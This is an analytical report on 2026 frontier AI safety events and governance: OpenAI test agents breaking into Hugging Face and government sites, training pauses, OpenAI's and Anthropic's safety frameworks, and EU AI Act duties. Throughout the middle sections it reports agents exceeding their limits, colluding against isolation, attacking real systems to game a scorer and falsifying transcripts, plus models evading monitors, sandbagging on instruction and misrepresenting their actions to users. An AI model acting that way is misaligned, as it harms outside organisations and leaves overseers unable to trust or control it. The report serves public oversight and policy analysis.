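Amazon tested the safeguards, and the NSA reportedly looked at the results. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers almost no uplift, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. A method that gets a model to do one blocked task may work on others, and UK AISI had already extended one of its own jailbreaks from single questions to multi-step tasks. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but outsiders cannot check this without the report.

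On that evidence, officials could defend a short pause as a precaution. It was reversible, and a real failure of the safeguards would have given the public a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. But the pause also hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks while open-weight models were catching up.

The jailbreak explains less well why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber classifiers to bypass and whose few users were already vetted. Restricting it makes more sense if officials were worried about foreigners gaining access to the capability itself, which also fits the reports about China. Yet the model was just as capable on 30 June as on 12 June. No official's reported account mentions the biological risks, on which Anthropic had been least sure of its judgement.

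Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". It has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. If the scale had existed in June, officials could have disputed that score. But the companies drafting the scale would also be judged by it, and the Commerce Department is not obliged to use it.

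## Test agents that broke into real systems in 2026

A few weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because of what outsiders might do with it, a model with no outside users did real damage while its developer was testing it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models entered real systems during tests.

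### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without the safeguards its customers get. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

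The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within a week, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They were a small share of the tens of thousands launched in the experiments. If there were 20,000, for example, 6% communicated and 3.5% attacked.

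Many of the agents that sought help from others had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible. These agents began looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

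OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, but also describes agents preoccupied with the scorer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. On both accounts, the agents were cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol had done inside METR's own tests. Redwood called the behavior score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme, according to Fortune (2026).

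The evidence for this motive is mostly the agents' written reasoning. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

For METR's investigation, three people spent only six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public information. METR also admits that in some judgement calls it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

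The evidence fits the motive METR inferred well, but it covers only about a week and doesn't show how training produced the behaviour. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that these investigations could take weeks or months.

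### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to act before Hugging Face noticed the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
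| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

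The decision of 27 June looks like the most serious mistake, because responders already knew the test was causing the activity. On 5 July, OpenAI again had evidence of what the agents could do, but it treated the problem largely as a software fault. It fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts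 to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Misconfigured tests and tests with internet access

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that OpenAI's agents had worked around their restrictions, while Anthropic, Meta and Google traced their incidents to tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside testing firm, made the mistake, so using an independent evaluator does not remove the danger.

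Misconfiguration let these models reach other organisations' systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. The company called this "motivated reasoning", and also noted that the model was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Mythos 5 treated real organisations as part of a test, which is the reverse of a model recognising a test and behaving well for it.

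In other cases, testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 such runs, or about 8% of runs (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). An unsanctioned action is not necessarily a break-in, and the rate would differ with other tasks, but few of the companies' disclosures give the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate.

OpenAI's agents also overstepped while searching United States government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The evaluation group Transluce said that agents apparently from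 OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. None of these agents had to escape from a sandbox to reach the sites, since their work already involved searching the web.

### Three pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July break-in. The pause applied to its latest models intended for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. This was a sensible place to intervene because OpenAI had found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had then reinforced it. In mid-August the company's largest planned runs were still on hold, partly because of the expected abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while smaller training runs and evaluations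 continued.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its in-house tests. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September.

OpenAI paused training again that month, and accounts of the reason differ. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause had also appeared to be connected to OpenAI's review of what its agents had done on government websites, because OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing the review. The dates support the first explanation. In a statement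 quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September, five days before the disclosure.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that the September pause had ended. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

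The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public evidence that it was safe to resume training therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

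### Inquiries in Australia and the United States

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model under evaluation gained access to non-public statistics in a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

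Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Australia thus depended on the company to look for and report its own misconduct, which is a strong argument for mandatory reporting. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a rule.

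OpenAI and the government in Canberra both contributed to the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays and worries within the government.

In its early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). That condition would give Australia leverage over companies that want to build data centres there, but none over a company that trains its models elsewhere and whose agent accesses an Australian website.

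The committee heard that, to find such cases, OpenAI is reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic said that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring let OpenAI alert New South Wales to another hack of a government system within 48 hours, much faster than before.

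In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and members of the Senate have begun inquiries, and two lawsuits make some of the most specific demands. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) reports that LASST, a nonprofit, wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing or running agents that can enter other people's systems without permission. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He seeks a temporary order against developing new models without safety limits approved by an outside party.

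Uthmeier's suit alleges dozens of attempted break-ins by the end of September, and tens of thousands of cases in which AI systems tried to get around safety limits. No court has yet confirmed these claims. If a court granted the order he seeks, outside approval would be required to develop a model, whereas most of the American measures described earlier apply only when a company wants to give others access.

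### Realism and containment

Testers remove safeguards to avoid understating what a model can do, but this also makes the test more dangerous. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the product, though the figure is OpenAI's own. The lower rate does not help a tester who needs to know what the model could do for an attacker who has bypassed those protections or stolen the weights.

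Isolation has a similar drawback. A sealed environment protects outsiders, but much real work requires web pages or new software, and a model without them may fail for reasons that would not stop an attacker. A crude imitation of the internet is also easier to recognise as a test, while a very convincing one might teach a model that what looks like a real company is usually a simulation, which is the mistake Mythos 5 made.

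More runs also mean more chances for a break-in. If one run in 1,000 led to an attempted break-in, a benchmark with 20,000 runs would produce about 20 attempts. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but at OpenAI they no longer were once the agents could share what they had found. A safety estimate based on single agents would have missed the effect of this sharing.

The break-in showed that hundreds of agents could divide up an attack among themselves, which none of the planned tests described so far had measured. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses, and thought it might be the last. It would be wrong to count this knowledge as a benefit of realistic testing, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and had to deal with the damage.

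Testing less would reduce the danger but leave outsiders with less evidence about unreleased models, as happened while Anthropic's external cyber evaluations were suspended. Developers can make tests safer without making them much less informative by removing impossible tasks, rewarding a model for reporting that a task is broken, and monitoring every test. OpenAI says it is working on all three. Monitoring is the least certain to work, given the falsified transcripts and the weakness that METR and Redwood found in it.

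All of this happened outside the release process. OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so a threshold that applied only at release would not have covered it. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 would not have required anyone to examine it either. A developer could write a short safety case for each dangerous test, covering what the agents can reach, who is watching them and what would make staff stop the test. OpenAI says its new procedures will make clear who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, a judgement that fell to whoever was on call on 27 June.

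## OpenAI's thresholds applied to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether to continue a dangerous test. The company does have written rules for its most capable models, and at the highest level they cover development as well as release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model with the strongest cyber functions restricted. Later that month it shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved in tests.

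### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it, if existing tools did not already make the harm possible, and if the harm would be immediate or beyond repair. Each risk has two thresholds:

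| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level goal |
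| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or keeps up five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework does not quantify. A Critical model must also meet that standard during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

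A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on evaluations from the previous few days, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It had already paused some training because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

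OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that the level had been reached. The company had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only that February.

The strongest evidence comes from tests supervised by OpenAI's security experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents, but were not allowed to offer it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke through the defences of a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official version, and Astra adapted its attack to that version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in 12 hours or less.

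The benchmark scores are less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspects some of those flaws appeared in its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

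Irregular, the outside testing firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI has described in detail cover one browser and one operating system. On the published evidence, OpenAI could have argued that Astra was only High. It took the more cautious reading, which fits its policy of treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

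Astra stayed below the top thresholds for the other two risks. It fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, below the indicative score for High in self-improvement. On four biology tests, three of them new, it scored below OpenAI's preliminary indicators for Critical.

### Why the top level did not stop the release

The framework's entry for Critical cyber capability requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt is therefore temporary, and OpenAI can end it itself. The entry also does not forbid release. The framework's general rule allows the release of any model once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so it could permit a restricted release of a Critical model.

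It is harder to say whether OpenAI did things in the right order. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High capability, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, but no new version seems to have appeared in the two weeks before the company announced that it had judged Astra Critical and the safeguards sufficient.

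That announcement is also the closest thing to a published Critical standard. It says safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These goals are reasonable, but an outsider could not test a safeguard against them because the announcement does not define "robustly" or "quickly".

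Some Astra training also continued in August under the stricter controls. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level, that training broke the instruction to halt, unless the controls of 7 August already met a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that they did, but only a summary of its full safeguards report is public.

The "Critical" level still affected development, though less than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

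The restrictions at launch deal mainly with misuse. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work at first, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version trained to refuse such requests. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with ten of them would have a 59% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.915¹⁰). These prompts are unusually hard, but this risk is why OpenAI adds classifiers and refuses a wider range of requests from suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms from these checks may stop honest users' tasks that are unrelated to cybersecurity.

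OpenAI guards against harmful actions by the model itself with training and with monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and its actions. Astra's capabilities make monitoring more necessary than it was for its predecessor, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is also harder to monitor. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed a sabotage task unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this on instruction and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

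On 5 November, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, who will use it to find and test security flaws (NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*). According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, it scored 48.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 42.4% for Astra. The framework has no level above Critical, so a model with much greater cyber skill than Astra will get the same label and trigger no further precautions.

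### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because of a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. It added honeypots, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged more serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

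On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute reported the reverse, that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were all simulated, so no real system was harmed.

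Because the classifiers were missing, 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer. Their absence does not explain the reversal, since OpenAI also ran its honeypot test without letting its safeguards intervene. Skill may explain part of the reversal, because a more capable model can complete attacks at a higher rate even if it attempts them no more often.

The setting probably matters as well. OpenAI designed its honeypots around an incident it had just studied, while the institute looked at a different kind of attack, and a model may learn to avoid one sort of trap without learning the general rule. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket similarly accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested but sees no proof that it will stay within its task elsewhere.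 It also notes that among the 34 flagged cases, Astra had bypassed a safeguard on a live system and read workplace messages with a credential it was not supposed to use.

On 9 September, OpenAI had already added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. That caveat deserves more weight than the honeypot test's result of zero. If Astra's good behaviour depends on the setting, the public's protection depends more heavily on the classifiers and monitors, and users whose work requires looser classifiers have less protection.

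### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, but confirmed to the Wall Street Journal in late September that it would not. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the new model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and used outside tools without asking for authorisation. It had improved in other ways, including being less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for a reluctance to finish work. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

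Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability determines how strong the safeguards must be, and its good behaviour counts as one of those safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release GPT-6 Astra at its highest danger level and later stop GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If it was also less honest and less inclined to stay within its authority, OpenAI would have had to rely more on the other safeguards, including monitors it already knew were weakening.

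The framework sets no limit on how often a model may mislead its users. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's deployment thresholds, but OpenAI does not seem to have published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set them before it saw the results. Other pressures may have contributed to the decision to shelve the update. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to require outside safety approval. Shelving an update also costs less than withholding a flagship, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Still, the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, and Anthropic launched a competing model the same day. The decision is among the clearest cases of a company's own alignment tests stopping one of its releases.

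As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra. It said it would train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6. On 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for updates to two smaller models. The card has sections on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users, the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Neither this card nor the launch of GPT-6 Cyber shows that OpenAI has fixed the shelved model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to deployment, including sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful requests.

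### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's commitment to stop was once firmer than OpenAI's. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and based the policy on published risk reports and roadmaps for safety work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

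Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also found some of its requirements for future models very hard for a single company to meet. On this view, keeping the old pledge would have done little good, and it is better for the company to have a policy it can follow than one it would have to break.

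The publication Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. The condition about a lead is also open to objection, because a company that pauses only when it is well ahead may never have to pause. Even open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by only months, and the leading companies are closer to one another than that.

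OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's because they apply to the strength of the safeguards and leave the instruction to halt in place.

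The difference in wording mattered little in practice that summer. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August although no pledge required it to, and OpenAI first paused after the Hugging Face incident, before it had found that Astra might be Critical. But these pauses lasted only weeks. A written commitment would matter most if safeguards took a year to build while competitors kept selling, and neither company has faced that situation yet.

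### A safety case before training begins

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A rule requiring them would also cover models a company never plans to release, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release. Before release, an assessor can test the finished model and perhaps argue that it is incapable of serious harm. Before training, the developer can only forecast what the run will produce, so most of the argument would have to rest on containment and monitoring, as in a safety case for a dangerous test. The developer could also divide the run into stages and require a new case whenever tests show abilities beyond the forecast.

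OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held back its largest run until smaller ones had provided more evidence about alignment and it had put new security requirements in place. The configuration error that led to the September pause happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted that run. It is unclear whether the model involved had any connection with the large run, but the episode shows that a safety case with a sound argument for containment can still fail because somebody got a setting wrong.

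A reviewer who only reads the case would probably miss an error like that. METR and Redwood found similar weaknesses by examining OpenAI's systems from the inside, which suggests that the reviewer needs permission to attack the containment as well as comment on the argument. OpenAI's proposal would be much less useful if the company reviewed its own cases.

### The developer as judge of its own product

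OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, set the indicative scores, ran most of the evaluations and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It also stood to earn money from the release. Even someone acting in good faith can, under pressure to launch, resolve each doubtful point in the product's favour and reach a mistaken judgement that cannot be traced to any single step.

OpenAI introduced three of the four Critical indicators for biology in the same system card that reported Astra's scores on them, and it describes the passing marks as preliminary. It took advice from 14 outside experts, and Astra scored far below the passing marks on these three tests. But if a later model comes close, OpenAI will have to decide whether the mark was right while also wanting to sell the model.

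OpenAI can reply that only the developer has full access to a model, and so can test versions that refuse nothing, compare stages of training and read the model's reasoning. The system card gives a supporting example. In one biology test, models had to pick proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many of the candidates would. OpenAI found by reading the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had got the number from a variable name in the test software, and it retired the test. An outsider with only the scores would probably have missed this.

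OpenAI did not always judge in its own favour. It declared Astra Critical on evidence that arguably fell short of the definition, and it gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to see the admission that a model misleads its users as advertising, even if a dangerous rating can also promote a product as powerful, as Marcus said of Mythos.

The reply shows that the developer must do much of the testing, but not that it should also have the final say, because a company can share its access with others. Irregular and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release, and SecureBio received a version trained not to refuse. The framework calls for such tests only when OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible, and it does not require anyone to wait for the results. The outside auditors promised in September's White House accord could fill part of that gap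 if they get similar access.

A modest rule would let outside testers publish their main findings, with dangerous details removed, before a Critical model goes on sale. The developer could still release the model. But if the AI Security Institute's result had been public by 3 September, OpenAI would have had to explain on launch day why a government test and its own honeypots gave conflicting results on whether Astra behaved better than the model it replaced.

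## Risk assessment as a legal duty in the European Union

OpenAI's own framework left it free to release GPT-6 Astra before outside testers had published their results. The European Union's AI Act makes risk assessment a legal duty for developers of the most capable models sold in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce that duty. By early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic several rounds of questions. It had not announced a formal investigation of either company, and no fine or restriction on a model was publicly known.

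### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act covers general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU and can spread at scale. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

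The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes this threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

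The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of danger, since a small, well-trained model can be better at hacking than a large, poorly trained one. But a developer can calculate that computing power before training starts, whereas the classified benchmark in the voluntary US framework can only sort models that already exist. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but only after someone notices the danger.

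### Four duties and a code for meeting them

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
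- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter takes a developer through five steps:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
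2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and threat scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. Compare the results with acceptance criteria, including tiers of risk that the developer defined in advance, mostly by capability.
4. Decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model.
5. Send the AI Office a model report, with the results and the reasons for the decision, before placing the model on the market.

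The procedure resembles those in the companies' own frameworks, but the listed risks differ. OpenAI's framework does not track manipulation, and the Code does not list automated AI research as a separate risk. The fourth step also covers development, so in principle a signatory may have to stop work on a model it does not plan to release.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". However, the Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two developers with identical test results could both follow it even if one released its model and the other did not.

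OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The law still applies to Meta. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means.

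### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €30 billion, the limit would be €900 million, close to the €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July under a different digital law.

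The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's legal analysis, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and he is probably right, since his firm represents developers in dealings with the Office. Some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on sale. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to answer questions about those data and copyright.

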